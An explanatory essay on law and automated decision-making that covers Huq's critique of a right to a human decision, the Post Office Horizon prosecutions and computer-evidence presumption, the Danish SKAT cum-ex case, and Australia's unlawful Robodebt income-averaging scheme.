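# Trust and Control in Law When Algorithms Make Decisions

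## What trust and control mean in law

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks use it to approve loans, employers to sort job applicants, and welfare agencies to check claims. Some American courts consult software when they set bail or pass sentence. Sometimes the software makes the decision alone, and sometimes an official signs off on its recommendation. In both cases, it operates within legal systems designed for human decision-makers. In those systems, the public can rely on a decision because somebody had the authority to make it, gave reasons for it and must answer for it if it was wrong.

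In their edited volume *Algorithmic Transformation and Diffusion of Power*, the German law professors Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Burchard (2025) argue that algorithms challenge "at least two core concepts of legal governance", namely trust and control. One reason is that algorithms rank people by standards that nobody worked out in a parliament, a court or any other place where people must justify a rule to those who live under it. If a legislature sets the income limit for a benefit, opponents can argue against it and a later majority can change it. A contractor may also set the score above which an agency stops a payment. That score works as a rule, but hardly anyone knows it exists. The editors therefore find it unclear where trust in such systems could develop.

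They also argue that decisions based on correlations and statistical probabilities concentrate social and economic power and can distort and discriminate. Officials must decide how much control to keep over the software, and societies how much control it should have over people.

### Trust, control and accountability

Trust is reliance on a decision-maker or system without checking each result oneself. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make such reliance justified, whether or not anyone relies. One often exists without the other. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) recounts that the city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The tool lost the trust it deserved, and in 2018, under community pressure, the city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. In the Frankfurt volume, Stefan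 Brink and Clarissa Henning describe the opposite case, in which citizens trust digital systems blindly and have little control over them.

Governments tend to want people to rely on AI and to be vaguer about the qualities that would justify relying on it, although the European Union's phrase "trustworthy AI" at least refers to those qualities. Drake, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Legal contestation of artificial intelligence-related decision-making in the United Kingdom*, cite a survey in which only about 32% of people trusted the AI sector. They blame part of the problem on policymakers' neglect of law and legal processes, which they think harmed both the quality of the systems and the public's opinion of them.

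Control is the power to understand, direct, correct or stop a decision process. In law, trust and control support each other, even though a person who checks everything has no need to trust anybody. A benefit claimant can rely on the welfare office without checking its work because superiors, auditors and courts have the power to check it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens (2007) complains that the word "accountability" now resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He confines it to a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Sanctions need not follow in every case, but Bovens insists that some consequence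 must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. An agency that publishes its source code makes it easier for a forum to examine its conduct, but publication alone does not make the agency answerable to that forum.

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Some writers on AI use the term more broadly. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), for example, applies it to any system that stays open to human intervention throughout its life. The narrower sense fits law better because it concerns what the affected person can do. An agency may answer fully to its auditors and still give a claimant no way to challenge its decision.

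### A claim that people refuse

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job in March and claims unemployment benefit for April. An officer finds wages on file for April and refuses the claim. The refusal has force only because a statute gives the agency power over such claims and lists the conditions for payment. An officer who refused her claim because she lived in the wrong district, which is not a listed condition, would be acting without legal authority, and a court could set the refusal aside.

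The officer must usually also write to her and say why. The letter tells her that the April wages are the problem, and it also limits the office's later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, on whom Huq draws, treats giving reasons as a commitment to apply them generally, so an office that refuses one person on a certain ground has to refuse the next on the same ground or explain the difference.

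The hearing comes next. In American law, due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, generally requires some chance to respond when an agency takes something from a particular person because of facts about that person. It gives no one a right to appear in person when a legislature lowers a benefit for everyone. The woman brings a letter from her old employer showing that the April wages were late payment for work she did in March. If the officer still refuses, she can appeal to a tribunal outside the office, which can call for the file and ask why the letter made no difference.

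Liability backs up the appeal. The agency may owe her arrears, and sometimes damages, and an official who abused the post may face discipline or prosecution. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, who had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice.

Few claimants go through all of this. Most complain about the decision but accept it. It is reasonable for them to rely on it as long as enough others appeal and officers know that any file may come back to them.

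### Written rules and learned models

Software can take two forms in that office. In a rule-based program, a person writes out the rule, such as refusing a claim if the wages on file for a month exceed the limit. Anyone who can read the code, or an honest description of it, can compare it with the statute. The danger is that the programmer mistranslates the statute. If the program counts wages in the month they were paid instead of the month the work was done, it repeats the error in every file.

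Nobody writes the decision rule of a learned model. Engineers collect past cases, say a hundred thousand old claims that investigators marked as honest or fraudulent, and run a procedure that adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs match those marks as closely as possible. In a simple version, the model multiplies each fact about a claim (x) by its weight (w) and adds up the results:

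score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The agency converts the total into a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as misreport wages. It then picks a cut-off and withholds payment from anyone who scores above it. A neural network repeats the multiplying and adding through many layers and transforms the totals between layers, so a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason. People can follow a simple model fairly easily, as Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan observe in *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), but even experts have to infer a neural network's reasoning from pairs of inputs and outputs. Some models also change as new data arrive, so the same person may get a different result a month later.

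Human choices shape this process throughout. Engineers choose the type of model and the past cases it learns from, and those cases reflect the habits of the people who handled them. Huq gives the example of old arrest records, through which police officers' assumptions about race can influence plans for where to send patrols.

Opacity is the inability of outsiders, or of the operator, to see why a system gave a result. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, separates three sources of it. A company or a state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The people who need to understand them may lack the technical literacy. Some opacity also comes from learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. A court order to disclose removes only secrecy. An expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of technical training, but few benefit claimants can afford one. Neither helps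 much with a network that its own engineers cannot interpret. Secrecy and technical illiteracy can also make a simple rule-based program opaque.

### The same claim, scored

Now suppose a learned model gives the woman a high risk score and the agency withholds her benefit because of it. The statute makes payment depend on conditions such as being out of work, not on whether she resembles people who cheated. An agency may well have the power to use scores to choose which files to inspect. But if it refuses payment because of a score alone, without legislative authorisation, its officials have in effect added a condition of their own.

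The reason in her letter is also inadequate, because "high risk" only restates the outcome. American credit law requires more, and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lenders must give a rejected applicant the main reasons. But if a model uses 500 inputs, she would learn nothing from the full list, and a short list would omit most of what affected her score. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in her data that would have altered the result, might help her more. If that change is "no wages in April", she knows which document to fetch. If it is a different postcode, she learns that the result depended on where she lives, but that doesn't help her prove her entitlement.

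At the hearing she can correct facts if she can find out which ones counted, but she cannot usefully dispute the weight the model gave them. On appeal, the vendor may plead trade secrecy, or the model may have changed since April. Liability is also harder to assign, because the officer followed the score, the agency bought the system in good faith and the vendor never decided a claim. In his chapter of the Frankfurt volume, Michael Bäuerle warns of this diffusion of responsibility in police and security work and looks to constitutional law to put responsibility back on someone. A rule-based program would lessen most of these problems, since the agency could at least state the rule it applied.

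Adding a human signature does not necessarily restore what the score removed. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for generative AI, software that writes text, to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The plan aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each recommendation, and the department would investigate the discrepancy after any revision. Five minutes is little time to read a transcript, and only referees who revised a draft would trigger an investigation. Given these pressures and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, referees would probably sign most drafts unchanged. Claimants would then receive written reasons, perhaps good ones, that the person who signed them had not worked out.

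### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the usual interpretation, a decision falls outside that category if it has meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the information, competence and authority to change the result.

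Huq doubts that the right has any sound general basis. He argues that because people design, train and maintain every model, the right can only mean that a person must review the case after the model has classified someone. That review hardly guarantees transparency, because other people's minds are "just as much black boxes" as learned models. Officials often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and courts need elaborate rules of evidence to examine testimony, just as engineers need special tools to examine a model. The state does not always give reasons for human decisions either. The United States Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and police officers stop people in the street without written grounds.

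As evidence on accuracy, he cites the federal sentencing guidelines, a sort of paper algorithm that the Supreme Court made non-binding on judges in 2005. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities. He also cites studies of probation officers, which found that their overrides of a risk-assessment tool made the predictions worse.

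The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious employee looked into it. He answers that people like her would not be the only ones to appeal to a human. Wealthier and better-educated people would be more likely to appeal, and some undeserving applicants, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", would persuade officials to give them money that should have gone to someone needier. He also argues that dignity is not a reason to prefer human decisions, since a hurried official judging a stranger's failings can humiliate her more than software does. Instead of a right to a human decision, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a model with sound training data that meets common industry standards and that auditors test as a whole. He excludes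 decisions that have an ethical component or lack adequate data.

Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania took up the argument after ChatGPT appeared. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he writes that claimants sometimes wait years for a human ruling, and that eBay users who go through the site's automated dispute service are more likely to return than users who never had a dispute.

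Much of this is persuasive, and it refutes the idea that a human decision is better simply for being human. Two steps are weaker. First, the studies of sentencing and probation concern punishment and forecasts, and nobody has a document that proves what they will do next year. The woman's April wages are a fact about the past, which she can prove with the letter. Second, Huq holds that the most pertinent question about Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it erred in her case. That matches American constitutional doctrine, which treats accuracy as a property of a procedure across many cases. It fits poorly with an ordinary benefits statute, which entitles each person who meets its conditions, so a tribunal cannot dismiss an appeal on the ground that the system is right about most other people.

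### What an official can answer for

Another reply starts from Huq's own concession that people can question a human decision-maker afterwards. He adds that sincerity and candour are problems, though ones the law does not treat as insoluble. On Bovens's definition, the concession matters more than Huq allows, because accountability never required knowing what went on in the officer's mind. When the tribunal asks why the employer's letter made no difference, the officer has to offer a ground. Even if the officer made it up that morning, it must be lawful, fit the file and hold for the next claimant. If it fails, the refusal is overturned and the officer's superiors may want to know why. Engineers can control a model by testing it, correcting it or switching it off, but they cannot oblige it to justify itself, and it has nothing to lose by being wrong.

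This argument shows that some person must be answerable, but not that a person must handle every file. The head of an agency can answer for the choice of model, data and cut-off, while a referee with five minutes per ruling can answer for very little. Kluttz and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people lose control over a system but are still blamed when it fails.

Other legal scholars also argue against Huq's side. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that machines should make decisions because humans make them badly, since judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside the systemic checks that Huq prefers. The two can coexist, and successful appeals can help auditors decide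 where to look.

Experiments on how fair affected people find algorithmic decisions have had mixed results. In a crowdsourced study, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and a way to appeal made a process seem fairer, while human oversight had no demonstrable effect. In later work she found that human intervention had a positive effect, and that perceptions varied with the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the origin of the data. These studies measure perceived fairness, which a courteous letter could improve without making the system any better, so they are evidence about trust more than about trustworthiness.

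Adam-Prassl (2026), a sympathetic reader of Article 22, tests the right against its various purposes, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that it "has failed on all counts". Huq turns to better machines, but Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". For the woman with the April wages, that could mean that officials publicly settle the permissible grounds for refusal before any model runs, a tribunal can reopen her claim afterwards, and a named person has the power to withdraw the system.

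## The Post Office prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

The woman with the April wages could at least ask a tribunal to examine what was behind her file. A defendant in England and Wales is in a weaker position when the evidence comes from a computer, because the criminal courts presume that the computer was working properly when it produced that evidence. The presumption is rebuttable, but the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software worked only if someone first shows that it may have been faulty. The rule makes trust in the computer the default and leaves the defendant to find a reason for doubt.

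### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 placed the burden of proof on the party using computer evidence. A statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly at the time or any fault had not affected the document. This test was easier to meet than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, because a witness who knew a computer's daily work did not have to be an expert.

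In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". According to *Evidence from computers*, by the barrister Stephen Mason, Parliament repealed the section in 1999 without replacing it, which left the courts with an old common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in working order. The Commission assumed that this phrase would cover computers and that the change would not burden defendants too heavily.

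Computers fit the phrase badly because, while a stopped clock is plainly broken, a program can run for years without visible trouble and go wrong only when certain events coincide. Mason quotes the software tester James Christie, whose bank statement recorded a fish supper he had bought in Ayrshire as bought at a café in Devon, 450 miles away. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the barrister Paul Marshall calls the Commission's reasoning a "colossal" error. In his view, it rested on two false beliefs, that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

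### How a shortfall became a conviction

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt.

A sub-postmaster also had to declare the accounts correct before the branch could move on to the next trading period. Anyone who could not pay the shortfall, or did not believe it was real, was tempted to declare cash that was not there and hope the error would correct itself. That declaration was the crime of false accounting, and the missing money looked like theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was charged with stealing about £36,000. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded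 guilty to false accounting.

Horizon could create such a debt when no money was missing. In one fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, a screen failed to close after a cash transfer of £8,000. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, and the branch ended up £24,000 short on paper. The person at the counter saw only a frozen screen and, later, a wrong total.

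The Post Office was the supposed victim of the theft, but it also investigated these cases, brought most of the prosecutions itself and owned the evidence. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 when the Law Commission consulted, and its Horizon prosecutions began in 2000, the year the repeal took effect. It did not have to prove in court that Horizon worked.

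A sub-postmaster could say that the computer was wrong, but saying so was not evidence of a fault. The evidence lay in Fujitsu's error records, and the Post Office, which knew of bugs that no operator could have noticed, did not disclose them. Defendants were caught in a circle: they needed the records to point to a fault, and without a fault to point to they had little ground for demanding the records. Those who pleaded guilty never got as far as asking. Horizon was an ordinary rule-based program, so its opacity came from secrecy and from the defendants' lack of technical help. Its engineers could trace a bug when they looked. (A vendor's trade secrecy can leave a defendant in a similar position, as with the commercial risk score in the American case of *State v. Loomis*.)

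### The judgments and the Act

It took 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, to rebut the presumption. They sued together with outside funding, used their own computer expert and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million opposing them. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

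That was a civil case, and it left the convictions standing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. In those 39 cases, Horizon data had been essential to the prosecution, and there was no independent evidence that money had gone missing. The court held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to its conscience. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. The ruling rested on the Post Office's conduct and left the presumption in place.

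Hundreds of people convicted because courts trusted the Horizon system wholesale had still not appealed when Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024. The Act quashed their convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting, allegedly committed in the course of post office work while the branch was using Horizon. No judge looked at the individual files, and ministers accepted that some guilty people would benefit. Solicitors Journal calls the legislation unprecedented.

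Counts of the victims vary, partly because other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, also brought cases. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* gives around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Far more people had paid shortfalls without going to court. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

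### Would the old rule have helped?

Solicitors Journal calls the repeal of section 69 "fatal" for the sub-postmasters. In its 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice instead attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and noted that no change to the presumption can protect a court from a party that misleads it.

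This argument has some force. If a store detective could vouch for a till, a Post Office or Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon. The convictions connected with Capture, a simpler accounting program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000, also support it, since section 69 was in force for nearly all of that time. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two of these convictions to the Court of Appeal. Karl Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reports that the Post Office is contesting the appeals on the ground that it is unclear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture. If the appeals succeed because the software was faulty, section 69 will have failed to protect the same kind of defendant as in the Horizon cases.

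Still, section 69 required a witness to testify that the computer had been working, and the defence could ask them what bugs the company knew about. Under the presumption, a prosecutor did not have to address the matter, and nobody was accountable, in Bovens's sense, for the claim that Horizon worked.

### Reform since 2025

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Its paper, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), gives the main argument for caution. Section 69 covered any document produced by a computer, which today could include every text message, email chain and social media post in a fraud or rape case. If prosecutors had to prove that each device worked properly, trials would slow down, and any defence lawyer could delay a routine driving case by questioning the equipment.

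The ministry therefore proposed distinguishing evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely captures. A new rule would cover accounting programs like Horizon and automated fraud detectors, but not messages, photographs, phone extraction reports or breathalyser readouts. The breathalyser exemption is odd, because the device calculates its reading and a driver can lose a licence based on the result. The ministry seems to have made this exemption for convenience.

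Some respondents wanted to go further. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It proposes that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove a system is reliable, and that prosecutors should treat its known errors as evidence that may help the defence. The ministry promised a summary of the responses. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, was still asking the government what the exercise had led to.

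She was moving an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation and look inside its black box. She withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a better one. It would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have to guarantee a fair opportunity to challenge it.

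This version answers most of the objection about cost, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only where it was in dispute. Courts would admit text messages that both sides accept, as they do now. It would help defendants like Hamilton less, since people who plead guilty dispute nothing, and people without the error records may not know what to dispute. It would need to include a duty to hand over those records before anyone enters a plea.

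The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to work through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House in March that the minister had sent him a letter comparing other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment as well, trusting the minister to continue.

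The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. It then approved draft rules, for ministers to discuss with the peers, that would promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One covers business records, and the other requires proof that information a person supplied was accurate when a machine's output depends on it. The draft would therefore tighten control over what people type into a system, but it probably would not cover a shortfall that Horizon had miscalculated from correct entries.

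The amendment rules that the committee made on 29 June 2026, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not include even these modest changes and left the part on hearsay evidence as it was. Almost seven years after the High Court found that Horizon often did not work properly, English courts still presume, as of late 2026, that a computer was working.

### The American proposal

American federal courts have no equally general presumption, but a party can often get machine output admitted with little scrutiny. It can authenticate a record by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results, and sometimes a certificate is enough. Expert witnesses face a stricter test under Rule 702, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. This leaves a gap when a party offers machine output that amounts to an expert opinion without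 calling an expert. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button".

His committee drafted Rule 707 to apply the Rule 702 standards to such output. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comments came in until February 2026. Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence", which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out literally covers a computer printout. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Others feared that the rule would invite lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according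 to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move the rule forward and rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give the other side notice in time to respond. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions another mini-conference planned for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

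The notice requirement would have helped a sub-postmaster, but the rest of the rule would probably not have applied to Horizon. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas Horizon added up transactions. The committee narrowed the rule to avoid covering every printout, but in doing so it also excluded the kind of software used to prosecute sub-postmasters.

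### Can a computer be deceived?

The Danish tax authority, SKAT, told an English court that it had been deceived into paying claims through its own largely automated system. Between August 2012 and July 2015 the system paid 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax, worth almost 12.1 billion kroner, or about £1.4 billion. The claims grew out of "cum-ex" trading, in which traders sell shares just before a dividend and deliver them just after. The timing blurs who owned the shares, so more than one party can reclaim a tax that was paid only once. SKAT sued Solo Capital Partners and others in London for fraudulent misrepresentation, and had to prove that it had relied on false statements when it paid.

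Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains why the claim failed in 2025. No person had relied on the statements, because the employee who processed the claims did not have to analyse them. Only the machine could have relied on them. English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement, an idea that goes back to *Renault v Fleetpro*, a 2007 case about car discounts. The judge in that case saw no objection in principle to holding that a misrepresentation can be made to a machine, provided the machine was set up to treat the transaction differently if it received the correct information.

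Whether a system relies on a false statement therefore depends on its design. If a refund form asks whether the applicant owned the shares on the relevant date, and the software rejects anyone who answers no, a fraudster who falsely answers yes has deceived the system, even though no official reads the form. SKAT produced no evidence that its system worked like this. It paid when a claim arrived in the correct form, whether or not the contents were true. The court described the controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that the traders had exploited the system without deceiving it, because the weak controls, not any false statement, had caused the payments.

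SKAT had argued that it ran a "trust-based approach" and expected applicants to be honest. Many tax systems work this way because they could not function if officials verified every return. This makes the judgment uncomfortable, because the less an authority checks, the harder it becomes to sue the people who lie to it. But an authority can trust applicants to tell the truth and still build a system in which the result depends on whether they do.

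The burden of proof also fell differently than in the Horizon trials, where the sub-postmasters had to show what was wrong with software that belonged to their prosecutor. SKAT had to show how its own software was designed, and it lost because it could not. It got permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027.

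## Robodebt and automated welfare debts without legal authority

SKAT paid out refunds without checking whether the claims were true. At about the time of its last payments, in July 2015, the Australian government began to do the reverse, using software to demand money back from people on benefits without checking whether they owed it. The scheme became known as Robodebt and ran until November 2019. In the judgment approving the final settlement, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. (All sums are in Australian dollars until the discussion of South Africa.)

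### Dividing a year by 26

Australian benefits for people who are out of work or studying depend on what they earn each fortnight, which they report to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office usually has only a total for the year. The Robodebt software spread that total evenly across fortnights, dividing a full year's income by 26, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference. If the person sent no evidence, or too little, the overpayment calculated from the average became a debt, which Centrelink could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

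The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that no official had to look at the file before the notice went out. Previously, a mismatch had given staff a reason to investigate. Moynihan's *Robodebt* explains that the government expected automation and private debt collectors to recover overpayments on a scale that individual civil servants could not match.

An example with invented, simplified rates shows the error. A person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, with no wages. The first $150 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit (the free area), and every dollar above it reduces the benefit by 60 cents (the taper):

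reduction = 0.6 × (income − 150)

A person truthfully reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefit and receives the full amount. The tax office has $26,000 on record for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software treats each benefit payment as too high by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = $510. Over the 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of $6,630, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. At the same rates, someone who is on benefit all year and earns $300 in every second fortnight should lose $90 in each of those 13 fortnights. Their average is $150 a fortnight, which is within the free area, so the calculation shows no reduction. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many people on benefits have less regular pay. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an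 expert who reported to the later public inquiry adds that it is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

### Six-year-old payslips

The woman with the April wages had to show that she met the conditions for her benefit, but an agency that claims a debt needs evidence that the debt exists. Centrelink often had none, because nobody can tell from an annual total what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It treated the fortnightly average of that total as correct until the recipient disproved it.

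Robodebt reviews went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In May 2016 Centrelink rang Rhys Cauzzo, who had worked as a casual florist while on income support, to ask about his earnings from 2010 and 2011. It then sent him notices for $28,000. In Now To Love's *A fraudulent $28,000 debt cost Jenny's son his life*, his mother, Jenny Miller, recalls going with him to a branch where staff would not explain how Centrelink had calculated the debt. Debt collectors sometimes called and texted him five times a day. He took his own life in January 2017, aged 28. Justice Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the scheme.

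Like the sub-postmasters, recipients had to answer a figure produced by someone else's computer. But Horizon's false shortfalls came from bugs, while the Robodebt software did what its designers intended and was simple enough to check with a calculator. Italian, French and Dutch courts have ruled that a state must understand the algorithms it uses, and the Australian government would probably have met that standard. Cauzzo faced ordinary secrecy, which a clear letter would have ended, but the letter would not have given him his old payslips or given Centrelink the power to act without evidence.

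Some recipients did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a separate category for people who, when Centrelink recalculated their debts without averaging, owed at least as much as it had recovered from them. Matching records was therefore a sensible way to choose which files to inspect. The scheme became unlawful when Centrelink skipped the inspection and raised debts from the average alone.

### The test case and the settlements

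Deanna Amato, a 33-year-old local government employee, learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government kept her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Carney (2019), a law professor, reports that Centrelink claimed $2,754 for a student payment she had received in 2012. Centrelink had sent the letters to an old address, so she did not know about the debt and had not disproved it.

Victoria Legal Aid took Amato's case to the Federal Court. The government conceded shortly before the hearing, and on 27 November 2019 the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the central point, that the conclusion that Amato owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". This means that the material before the decision-maker could not support the conclusion, whatever the official's state of mind. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government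 loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government also conceded that the 10 per cent penalty it had added to her debt was unlawful. In the invented example, such a penalty would have added $663.

The orders in Amato concerned one woman's debt, but a class action had begun eight days earlier. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement of $112 million, on top of the refunds. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the action covered about 648,000 people, but only certain groups received a share, as interest on money the government had taken. The court also declared that, subject to some exceptions, decisions based solely on income averaging were invalid.

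Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, reopened the case in 2024 after a public inquiry uncovered documents their lawyers had never seen. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more: $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the scheme. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, and Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total.

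Claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,750, or $1,000 if they never repaid anything but can show that the demand harmed them. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be complete by March 2027 and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants who choose individual assessment must document their finances for the government a second time, as evidence of their losses.

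### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in its July 2023 report that averaging, as Centrelink used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Justice Beach quotes the Commission's account of how the warning disappeared.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the statute required a person's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, put the plan to ministers in a minute that mentioned the likely need for new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely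 claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the plan as the main part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Morrison told the commission that he set the policy direction and expected the public service to deliver it. Ministers cannot check every legal opinion, and it is usually reasonable for them to rely on their departments. But the minute he signed included a warning that legislation might be needed. Cabinet had less reason to ask about this, because the proposal it received no longer contained the warning. If the government had asked Parliament to authorise averaging, opponents could have worked through an example like the one above in public.

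Some recipients challenged their debts, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging. Centrelink corrected the debts of those who appealed but kept using the same calculation for others. Appeals by a few people protect the rest only if the agency changes its practice when it loses. Most recipients did not appeal, and their debts stood.

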